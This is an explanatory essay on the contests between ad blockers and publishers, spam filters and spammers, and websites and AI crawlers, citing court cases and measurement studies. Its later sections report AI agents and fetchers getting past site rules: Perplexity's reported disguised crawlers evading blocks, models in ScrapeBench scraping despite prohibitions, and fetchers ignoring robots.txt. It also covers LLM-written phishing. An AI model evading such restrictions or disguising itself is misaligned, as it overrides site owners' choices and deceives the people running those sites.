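Facebook was already testing the labelling argument in August 2016, when it made the code of its ads almost identical to that of ordinary posts. Adblock Plus found a remaining difference and updated its rules a few days later. Facebook changed its code again, and when Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017, Adblock Plus still couldn't block ads in the news feed. They say the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year.

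Their own tool could still find those ads by the word "Sponsored". Tramèr and colleagues report that Facebook then wrote the label in increasingly convoluted code, which people still saw as "Sponsored" but which routinely got past uBlock Origin, another popular blocker. The labelling rules exist to protect human readers, so a label that only software fails to recognise seems to comply.

An ad blocker can get round tricks in a page's code by examining the finished page as a picture. Tramèr and colleagues tested that defence with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They fooled all seven visual ad detectors they attacked, making ads pass as content or content pass as ads. A single alteration worked on nearly every combination of website and ad. In one demonstration, a malicious Facebook user posted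 an image that made the blocker hide someone else's post.

This undermines one step in the earlier argument. Storey and colleagues had considered publishers who blur their ad labels to confuse software, as a CAPTCHA does, and answered that the blurring would also inconvenience readers. An alteration that readers can't see doesn't inconvenience them. The publisher also has more time, because it can download the blocker and prepare an attack in advance, while the blocker has to judge each page as it loads. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the new race probably favours publishers. Their attacks were experiments, some of them on stand-ins for unreleased products, and Facebook was managing with simpler tricks. But the attacks make it hard to keep believing that the duty to label ads is enough to ensure that users win.

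### Google changes the rules

Google then cast doubt on the assumption about browsers. It makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and Gamba and colleagues describe the company as the largest seller of the kind of advertising that blockers remove. In late 2018 it announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. Previously, a blocker inspected each request as the browser made it and decided whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, a blocker gives Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance and Chrome applies them, with limits on how many the list may contain. Google said that this would protect people from malicious extensions and might make Chrome faster, but blocker developers suspected another motive.

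Gamba and colleagues write that the practical effect was to reduce blockers' capability substantially, and cite a critique from 2021. Later measurements don't support this, at least for ordinary display ads. In November 2024, researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt visited 114 ad-funded websites ten times with the old and new versions of four blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. They report in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) that the new versions blocked an average of 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and that neither difference was statistically significant. The most visible change was cosmetic, in that the new versions more often left an empty frame where an ad had been. Only the new versions left one in 14 of 100 comparisons, and only the old versions did in two.

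The result is reassuring but limited. Blockers typically removed only two or three ads per site, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of somewhat under one ad, so the main test could have missed a moderate loss. Two further samples of nearly 200 sites each gave the same answer, which strengthens the finding. The researchers also left out video ads and sites that try to defeat blockers. Blockers most need to react quickly on those sites, and a fixed list of rules would hurt them most there.

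Blockers survived on Chrome partly because their developers spent years rewriting them, and partly because Google raised the limits on rules after the developers complained. Google could withdraw its concessions. It could also go further, for example by having the browser certify to websites that nobody has modified it, which would remove the user's advantage in the four-state model.

Google has set rules for publishers as well. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google co-founded with advertising and publishing groups, published a list of unacceptable ad formats. Gamba and colleagues report that by 2019 Chrome was filtering ads in those formats for all its users, whether or not they had installed a blocker. Neither the volunteers behind the filter lists nor consumer groups had a formal seat in the Coalition.

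Storey and colleagues were right that some browsers would keep supporting ad blockers. Firefox kept the old extension rules, and Brave applies the community's filter lists itself. But people who dislike Google's terms now have to switch browsers, which is more trouble than installing an extension.

### Tolerate, refuse or charge

A publisher can earn money from someone who uses an ad blocker without defeating the blocker. Vratonjic and colleagues model each visit as a game. The site first decides whether to pay for ad-blocker detection, and the user then decides whether to block ads. Next, the site offers the page either with ads or for a fee, and a user who faces a fee pays or leaves. Let *b* be the page's value to the user, *a* the annoyance of its ads, *s* the fee, *r* the site's advertising revenue from the visit, and *k* the burden of using a blocker.

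Without detection the site has to guess. If it believes that the user blocks with probability *q*, offering the page with ads brings in (1 − *q*)*r* on average. A fee brings in *s*, as long as the page is worth that much to the user. When ads normally pay better than the fee, the site should therefore switch to charging once

*q* > (*r* − *s*) / *r*

With invented prices of four cents for the ads and three for the fee, that happens when the chance of blocking passes 25%.

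Detection lets the site show ads to visitors who accept them and charge a fee, *s*, to those who don't. A user who would pay if necessary gets *b* − *a* by accepting the ads and *b* − *s* − *k* by blocking them, so blocking is worthwhile only if *a* > *s* + *k*. When the site couldn't detect blockers and offered the page with ads, *a* > *k* was enough. Detection therefore raises the threshold for blocking by exactly the fee, without the site having to get an ad past the blocker.

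This does nothing about people who hate the ads and wouldn't pay either. In the model, the site earns nothing from them whether it lets them in or shuts them out, so it has no reason to prefer either. (The model represents shutting a user out as a fee the user declines.) Real publishers do have reasons to choose between them. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which a hard wall, which admits readers only after they turn off their ad blockers, reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers. A softer approach with less intrusive ads kept more of the audience, and some readers gradually agreed to turn off the blocker for the site.

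Vratonjic and colleagues also simulated a site with a million page views a day and prices partly based on the *Financial Times*. When half the visitors were potential blockers, deciding visitor by visitor whether to show ads or charge a fee earned the site about 16% more than charging everybody, and it served 73% of visitors instead of 25%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much people dislike ads, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the amounts.

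YouTube, which Google owns, has applied this logic since 2023, when it began telling viewers with ad blockers to allow ads or subscribe to its ad-free Premium service. It stopped playing videos for some who did neither. Blocker developers responded by updating their filters frequently. YouTube is better placed than Forbes to insist, because a viewer who leaves often can't find the same video elsewhere. It also delivers both the videos and the ads, so it can splice them into a single stream, leaving no separate request for a filter list to block. Facebook also serves its own ads, and both sites have given blockers much more trouble than the average news site, which gets its ads from outside networks at well-known addresses.

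### Paying the blocker

On much of the rest of the web, the two sides reached a commercial settlement. In 2011 Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, introduced Acceptable Ads, which lets through ads that meet its criteria for size, placement, animation and labelling. Adblock Plus shows these ads by default, and larger advertisers pay Eyeo to be included. Gamba and colleagues observe that this shifted the dispute from whether anyone may block ads to which formats qualify and at what price.

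Under Acceptable Ads, the companies whose ads a blocker would otherwise remove pay the blocker's developer, whereas the platform charges the software's developer when Cloudflare offers pay per crawl or Yelp sells access to its data. Eyeo could charge because it had many users whom advertisers couldn't otherwise reach. By one estimate, Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

Raymond Hill's uBlock Origin did not join in. It has no paid exceptions and lets users choose their own filter lists. In August 2024 it had more than 34 million Chrome users, compared with more than 45 million for the older version of Adblock Plus, so people who reject the settlement have a popular alternative. That alternative presumably also limits how many ads Eyeo can let through before its users leave.

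Ad blocking has therefore persisted without becoming the norm, though nobody has a good count. The estimates that Storey and colleagues collected for 2015 and 2016 range from 11% of users worldwide to 26% of devices in an 11-country survey. *Privacy vs. Profit* gives 31.5% of internet users, a figure it takes from a marketing website. These sources measure different things and can't establish a trend, but they suggest that a substantial minority of people block ads. Most publishers seem able to tolerate this. They show ads to the majority, lose some revenue on the rest, and recover part of it through subscriptions or whitelisted ads. The result is roughly an equilibrium in which ad blocking continues.

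### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

The German publisher Axel Springer never accepted the arrangement and first sued Eyeo in 2014, mainly on grounds of unfair competition, according to CMS, the law firm that represents Eyeo. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for Eyeo in April 2018. It reasoned that the user alone decides whether to run Adblock Plus, so Eyeo doesn't interfere directly with Springer's business, according to a summary by the FSFE (2025), a group that campaigns for free software. User consent also helped Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit in 2026.

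Eyeo's paid exceptions also raised a competition-law objection. In 2019 the same court told a lower court to reconsider whether the provider of an ad blocker held a dominant position, because websites might have no other commercially viable way to reach its users. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a finding of dominance could make the blocker unlawful. By collecting so many users behind one whitelist, a blocker's developer may itself have gained control over websites' access to them.

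Springer sued again in 2019, this time under copyright law. It argued that the code of its web pages is a computer program, and that this program includes the structures a browser builds in memory while preparing a page for display. Because Adblock Plus changes those structures, Springer argued, it makes an unauthorised adaptation of the program. Two Hamburg courts rejected the claim. In 2023 the higher court reasoned that the blocker doesn't change the files Springer sends and affects only how the program runs.

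On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set aside the part of that decision about altering the program and sent it back to Hamburg. It rejected the rest of Springer's appeal as inadmissible, so Springer still loses on its separate claims that loading the page's file into the user's memory and reproducing the page's visible design were unauthorised copying. In its judgment, *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), the court criticised the Hamburg court's reasoning but did not find that ad blocking infringes copyright. It said the Hamburg court had never made clear what the protected program was supposed to be. It also found a contradiction in the lower court's view that the blocker merely affected the program's running, since that court had accepted that the blocker overwrote commands and changed code. Finally, it said the lower court had ignored Springer's argument that a browser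 runs on an intermediate code, derived from the page, which might itself deserve protection.

The Hamburg court must now decide whether any of this code counts as a protected program and whether Adblock Plus alters it. If so, it must also decide whether Springer consented to the change, whether the law permits it anyway, and whether Eyeo is responsible for what happens in its users' browsers. No new ruling has been reported. Eyeo's *German court decision* objects that Springer's theory would make infringers of people who enlarge the text on a page or block trackers. This is a serious difficulty for Springer, because the theory doesn't obviously distinguish ad blockers from other tools that change how a page appears. The theory could also cover an AI agent's browser extension if the extension rewrites pages as well as reading them.

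## Email spam and the filters

Most people are glad when their email provider hides spam, and almost nobody asks to receive it. By contrast, people choose to install ad blockers against publishers' wishes and to send Comet into Amazon against Amazon's. Spammers still send a lot of email, and Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam. But people with an account at a large provider see very little of it.

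### How the filters developed

The earliest filters looked for suspicious words, and spammers got round them with misspellings. Mail servers then began consulting blacklists, shared lists of network addresses that have recently sent spam. Spammers responded by sending from other people's computers, as *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes. This led to the large botnets, networks of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely.

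Learned classifiers replaced fixed lists of words. They count how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, and combine the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all mail is spam and that a word appears in 5% of spam but only 0.1% of wanted mail. A message containing that word is then about 98% likely to be spam (0.05 / 0.051). The classifiers improve as recipients correct their mistakes. Spammers responded by using software to make every message slightly different, and by sending more messages. Kanich and colleagues thought that these adaptations had changed how spammers deliver spam but had done little about the problem.

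Large providers also keep a reputation for each sender, based on how much it sends and how often recipients complain. A reputation is of little use if anyone can borrow it, and email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line, much as a client can put anything in its user-agent string. Three standards deal with this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
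- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that SPF or DKIM has verified, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

A spammer can register a domain and pass all three checks, so authentication doesn't prove that anybody wants the message. But it does mean that complaints count against the right domain, and that a spammer who abandons a domain with a bad reputation has to start again with an unknown one.

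### What a spam campaign earned

Kanich and colleagues measured a spam campaign by infiltrating Storm, a botnet whose operators sent orders to infected computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediates and altered some of the orders so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payment details, and the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

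| Stage, over 26 days | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. All but one were for "male-enhancement" products.

These numbers can be put into the condition that an evader continues only while *p* × *V* > *c*. The success rate *p* was one sale in 12.4 million messages. An average order was worth about $98, of which the spammer would have kept roughly half as commission, so *V* was about $49. A million messages therefore earned just under $4. The going rate to have a million messages sent was a little under $80, so a spammer who paid it would have needed about 20 times as many sales to break even.

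The Storm botnet kept sending spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main cost was the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, from which they estimated total sales of $3.5 million a year. That estimate depends on 28 sales in one campaign, and they warned other researchers not to apply their conversion rates elsewhere. Still, the margin seems to have been thin enough that a moderate rise in costs would have hurt the business.

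The filters at large providers were already very good. Of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, roughly one in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. One blacklist eventually included 81% of the infected computers that reported on their deliveries. But a large number of smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter, and sending more messages cost Storm almost nothing. When *c* is that low, a spammer may respond to a filter that cuts *p* to a tenth by sending ten times as many messages, so filters can stop nearly every message without making spam rarer.

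### Cutting off the payments

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a way to raise *c* by finding out which of the services behind spam would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, identified the sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to find out who shipped the goods and which banks took the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

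The banks were a chokepoint because sellers relied on only a few and could not easily replace them. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company registering almost 40% of the spammers' domains, but spammers could easily register a new domain elsewhere, and it could cost less than a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

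Visa and the owners of the copied brands soon tested the idea. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years, during which Visa tightened its rules and brand owners began to complain about individual accounts. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect site, see which bank took the payment, and complain to the card network. The network then pressed the bank to act, with fines if it didn't. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

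The sellers often stayed in business. After 69% of the closures that followed a complaint, the seller's next successful payment went through a different bank, compared with 46% of closures without a known complaint. The researchers could buy nothing more after 21% of closures with a complaint and 18% of those without, which is nearly the same. So the complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive because banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

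Counterfeit software was the exception. One large software company pursued every programme that sold copies of its products, and complained again each time a seller found a new bank. Sellers began to shut down in late November 2011, and a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling software had closed. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about copies of its products.

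The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough. Some sellers hid the nature of their transactions from the card networks or switched from brand names to generic drugs. Others tried to screen out investigators by telephoning new customers or demanding identity documents. One person who advertised for such a programme said only about 10% of orders were now going through. The sellers now had a false-positive problem too, because screening out test buyers also drove away real customers.

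This campaign resembles the dispute over agents more closely than spam filtering does, because the customers wanted the pills, just as Comet's users want it to shop for them. Cutting off payments still did the sellers serious damage, but it worked because they were breaking the card networks' rules. A customer who pays Amazon through Comet is making an ordinary purchase from a legitimate shop, and Visa has no obvious reason to refuse it.

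Google applied similar reasoning to people who register accounts in bulk for spam and other abuse. Google (2015) reported that it had raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40% by studying these people's supply chain. An increase of that size would matter to a business with Storm's margins, but probably not to a thief who expects thousands of dollars from one victim.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

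In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced new rules for bulk senders of mail to their users, which would take effect in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Such a sender must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. It should also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%. Google enforced the rules gradually and tightened enforcement in November 2025, which can include delaying or rejecting mail that breaks them.

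Senders largely complied. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in the first year, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures reported in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. An earlier, milder rule requiring some form of authentication from every sender had already reduced such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

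It is much less clear that the rules reduced spam. The count of unauthenticated messages falls if spammers stop sending them, but also if spammers start signing them. The fall of 265 billion messages is also modest. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so the fall equals about 18 days' worth. Kaspersky's figure of 45% is for 2025, when the rules had been in force for more than a year.

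Google said in the same 2023 announcement that Gmail keeps more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malicious software out of inboxes. If so, fewer than about 15 million such messages a day reached Gmail users' inboxes. Google can't count the spam that neither its filter nor its users notice, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The figure also leaves out wanted mail that is wrongly sent to the spam folder.

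### Spam written by AI

Language models can write fluent text cheaply, so filters and readers can no longer rely on clumsy wording to spot spam. Researchers at Columbia University and the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam in Barracuda's data in April 2025, but only about 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. They calibrated their method on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written.

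Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) says that the AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer errors, and that attackers seem to test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and correct their grammar.

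The study sampled only malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how many AI-written ones escaped. But there are reasons to think that better prose hasn't made the filters ineffective. Storm's software was already varying every message in 2008. A language model can vary them more convincingly, but it can't get a network address off a blacklist or erase a domain's history of complaints.

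A bigger change would be mass-produced mail that is personal to each recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested such mail on about 7,700 university employees as part of the university's security training. Their software searched the web for each address, and AI models running on the researchers' own hardware turned the results into a profile and then an email. Of those who received a personalised email, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with roughly 4% for generic emails, whether a person or an AI model had written them. An expert who wrote 100 personalised emails by hand achieved a click rate of 24.2%, but needed almost 12 hours.

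The AI-written emails cost about three cents each, roughly 375 times the price of bulk delivery at the time of the Storm campaign ($80 per million). At a 10% click rate, each click costs 30 cents. Only one visitor in 376 bought something in the Storm campaign, so at that rate a pharmacy spammer would spend about $113 on clicks to earn a $49 commission. Someone trying to steal an employee's password could easily afford the emails. Personalisation is therefore more likely to spread in fraud against valuable targets than in ordinary advertising spam, at least until it becomes much cheaper.

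The university let the test emails past its spam filter, so the experiment measured how people respond, not whether a filter would have caught the messages. Most attackers may not have adopted the technique yet. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on social media posts with targeted phishing emails from real attacks. The real ones scored 8.6% for personalisation, against 75–92% for the AI-written ones. But some of the real emails date from before 2023, so the comparison may understate how much attackers personalise their emails now.

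### Why the filters can hold

Spam is roughly in equilibrium. Spammers continue because sending costs little and a few messages get through, while providers can hide so much spam from users that they have little need to stop it at the source. Filtering works at the inbox, although efforts to keep spam off the network as a whole have failed.

Spam filtering depends above all on recipients wanting spam blocked. Each time someone reports a message as spam, the provider gets a new example for its classifier and a mark against the sender, and Google's complaint limits rely entirely on these reports. Recipients also tolerate some mistakes because they can retrieve a legitimate message from the spam folder. Amazon gets no such help against Comet, because the person best placed to report the agent is the customer who sent it. If Amazon wrongly blocks an order, the customer may buy from another shop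 instead.

Spam is also common, which makes it much easier to filter accurately. In the earlier example, where agents were rare, only 49% of the sessions the detector flagged came from agents. If the same detector were used on email, 45% of which is spam, about 99% of the messages it flagged would be spam.

The large providers have a further advantage because legitimate senders need them. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024. Senders did this because Gmail and Yahoo offered them a better chance of reaching the inbox in return. Amazon, by contrast, wanted Comet to identify itself but didn't promise it access.

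Some of the burden of spam filtering falls on small organisations that send wanted mail. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company for businesses, 36.9% of senders did not know about the new requirements. Many of them send too little mail for the bulk rules to apply, but the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* says that some of the measures cover every sender. AWS's *An Overview of Bulk Sender Changes at Yahoo/Gmail* adds that a sender below the threshold can also fall under the rules if enough recipients mark its mail as spam.

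Even a small sender can cross the threshold, and Google never removes bulk status. A charity that emails 5,000 Gmail users about a single Christmas appeal is a bulk sender from then on. If it later writes to 300 of them and one person reports the message as spam, its complaint rate for the day is 0.33%. It then can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. A large retailer can employ someone to monitor its complaint rate, but the charity may not learn of a problem until its supporters ask why they have stopped hearing from it.

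## Web scrapers and AI crawlers

A scraper is a program that copies web pages for use elsewhere. Search engines copy pages too, but most site owners accept this because search engines send them visitors. AI companies use pages to train their models and answer users' questions, but send far fewer visitors back. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of 900 American adults, who clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Many publishers now want AI companies to pay or stay away, but have struggled to make them do either.

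### Why scraping is hard to stop

A publisher that wants readers has to show its pages to strangers. A scraper needs only one good copy of each page, and it can try again from another address if the site refuses it. Suppose each attempt costs a tenth of a cent and a filter stops 95% of them. The scraper then needs an average of 20 attempts per page, which cost two cents in total and may still be worth paying for.

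Real prices are of that order. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents each. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a page they fetched for another, and may keep the copy for half an hour to more than a day. If ten answers use the same copy, scraping costs less than a quarter of a cent per answer even at the highest price.

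The simplest defence is to block data centre addresses, but scrapers get round it by renting home internet addresses. A residential proxy network passes its customers' requests through devices in other people's homes, so the requests appear to come from ordinary households. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that some of these devices, such as cheap streaming boxes, come with the proxy software preinstalled. Others join the network when the owner downloads an app with hidden proxy code. A site that blocks such an address also blocks the household, which usually doesn't know why.

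At least one large AI company's traffic looks as if it comes through residential proxies. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent 8,286 requests to test sites that Chen and colleagues ran, from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. The researchers checked 100 of the requests by hand and traced 62 to internet or phone companies. Those companies often rent out servers as well, so the addresses alone can't prove that xAI uses residential proxies.

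Heavy spending doesn't reliably keep scrapers out. Google spent millions of dollars and tens of thousands of working hours on SearchGuard, a system to protect its search results from scrapers. SerpApi, a company that sells copies of those results, got past it, according to TollBit's summary of Google's lawsuit. TollBit also bought top-tier subscriptions to commercial scrapers and tried them on 30 publishers' sites. Some returned the full text of paywalled articles. The scrapers failed completely in three cases, where the publisher's server withheld the article instead of sending it to the browser and hiding it there. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI companies, so it benefits when publishers worry about scraping, but they can easily repeat this test themselves.

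### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

Most sites still rely on robots.txt, a file of instructions that crawlers can ignore. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a legal paper, notes that ignoring the file isn't clearly illegal and that many site owners probably don't know it exists. For a long time, robots.txt was a tolerable way to manage well-known crawlers.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how far bots voluntarily comply with robots.txt. In early 2025 they put four versions of the file on one of their university's websites, for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions. In the second they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, in the third they asked most bots to stay within one section, and in the fourth they asked most bots to stay out of the site. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the single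 section and 26% with the full ban. The 62% overstates how much bots responded to the request, since many had already been waiting 30 seconds between pages.

Bots differed widely in how often they obeyed the full ban. The table gives the share of each bot's requests that complied, meaning they fetched only robots.txt.

| Bot | Company | Had promised to obey | Compliance with full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
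| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

Some of the failures to comply may have come from impostors using these bots' names. Automated browsers that gave no name of their own complied about 1% of the time. The data come from one university site, but they suggest that in early 2025 the best-known AI companies mostly kept their word.

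Later figures are higher. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier share, and Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter was 30%. Part of the rise may come from sites adding bans rather than bots behaving worse, because a request counts as a bypass only if the site has forbidden it.

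New bans can't explain one change in ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages for ChatGPT. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise that this fetcher would obey robots.txt from its documentation, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI now says that the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity and Google say much the same about their fetchers, while Anthropic says that its fetcher obeys robots.txt. Chen and colleagues' server logs from September to November 2026 match these statements. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. None of the requests that the researchers could attribute to xAI were for robots.txt either.

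The test sites allowed every crawler, so no crawler broke a rule, but a fetcher that doesn't read a site's rules is unlikely to follow them. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to TollBit data that PPC Land also reports.

OpenAI's use of web pages is closer to a search engine's than a browser's, and robots.txt was written for search engines. A browser shows a page to the person who asked for it, whereas OpenAI keeps a copy and uses it to answer other people's questions. OpenAI's argument still has some merit, because a person doesn't check robots.txt before opening a link, and arguably a program that opens it for them doesn't need to either.

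A site can lose control of its pages even when every AI crawler obeys its blocks. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting bot different made-up facts, such as a different home town for the same fictional person. They asked chatbots about the sites and worked out from the answers which bot had collected the facts. Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated material shown only to a search engine's crawler, and six repeated material shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. When the researchers took half of the sites offline and used robots.txt to ban bots from the rest, 12 chatbots kept repeating material from both groups of sites. The researchers added the ban after search engines had indexed the pages, so an earlier ban might have worked better. But a publisher that wants to keep its pages out of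 these chatbots may also have to leave search engines, which few publishers can do without.

A site can't count on an AI agent to look for its rules and follow them unprompted. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six models by telling them to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular sites whose terms or robots.txt forbid it. Five models almost never refrained, and Grok refrained 11% of the time. When the prompt included the site's rules and a stern legal warning, Claude and Gemini refrained in about 86% of cases, but Qwen in only 14%. However, fetching one front page is a very small offence, and the 180 people who took a similar test complied about as rarely as the models.

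### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Some scrapers go beyond ignoring a site's request and disguise themselves once the site has refused them. Perplexity, which develops Comet, was accused of this in August 2025, the same month Amazon says Comet got past its barrier. Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they banned its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name.

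Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test of Perplexity's crawlers. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover. It banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

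Cloudflare found that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, other requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks. Cloudflare estimated that there were 3–6 million of these requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt ban and showed it a block page instead.

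Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. According to The Verge Today, Perplexity said that the 3–6 million requests were unrelated BrowserBase traffic and that it used the service only "occasionally". It also said that its agents fetch only what they need to fulfill a user's request.

BrowserBase may well account for much of the traffic, but it doesn't explain the test domains well, because the contents of those pages ended up in Perplexity's answers. If BrowserBase fetched the pages, it was presumably doing so for Perplexity. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since it sells bot blocking and had begun, a month earlier, to offer publishers a way to charge crawlers. But its test was simple and included a sensible comparison.

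The disguise worked only against blocks that relied on the crawler's name. Cloudflare says its bot detection recognised all the hidden traffic as automated, and none of it could pass the challenges Cloudflare sets for suspicious visitors. When a block succeeded, Perplexity relied on other sources and its answers became vaguer. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the hidden crawler's fingerprint to a blocking rule that even its free customers could use. It also predicted that the crawler's behaviour would change as soon as the findings were published.

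### Blocking by default and charging for access

Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Defaults matter because many people who want protection don't know how to get it. Liu and Savage (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many wanted tools like robots.txt but didn't know how to use them or lacked the necessary control over their own sites. By August 2025, more than 2.5 million websites were using Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training.

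In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI bots into three categories, according to PPC Land. "Training" covers crawlers that collect material for models, and "Search" covers those that index pages to answer questions later. "Agent" covers bots that act for a person in real time, such as ChatGPT-User or Claude operating a Chrome browser. For domains that joined from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with advertisements, while still allowing Search bots. It reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a human visitor. The default can only stop agents that Cloudflare recognises.

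Under a second rule, due to start the same day, Cloudflare would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot for any customer that blocked Training, because their operators use them for both search and training. This puts pressure on Google to run separate crawlers. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, which gives it some of the power that Gmail has over bulk senders. But a publisher that shuts out Googlebot risks disappearing from the largest search engine. Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic even if it stays in Google's results. PPC Land cites researchers at Rutgers and Wharton who found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. The loss showed up in data on human browsing, so it wasn't only due to the missing bots.

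Cloudflare launched pay per crawl in July 2025 to give publishers an alternative to blocking. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, explains that a publisher can let a crawler in free, block it or charge it a flat price for each request. The crawler's operator has to register, and the crawler has to sign its requests using Web Bot Auth so that nobody else can run up its bill.

There is little sign that pay per crawl has caught on. It began as a private trial, and no public figures show how many AI companies have paid or what publishers have earned. In July 2026 Cloudflare moved towards "pay per use", which pays a publisher when an AI service uses its work in an answer, according to a separate article by PPC Land (2026). This addresses a weakness of pay per crawl, which pays the publisher once for a copy that may serve many users. However, the publisher can't see what an AI company does with a page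 after crawling it, so pay per use presumably relies on AI companies to report their own use honestly.

### What the courts have allowed

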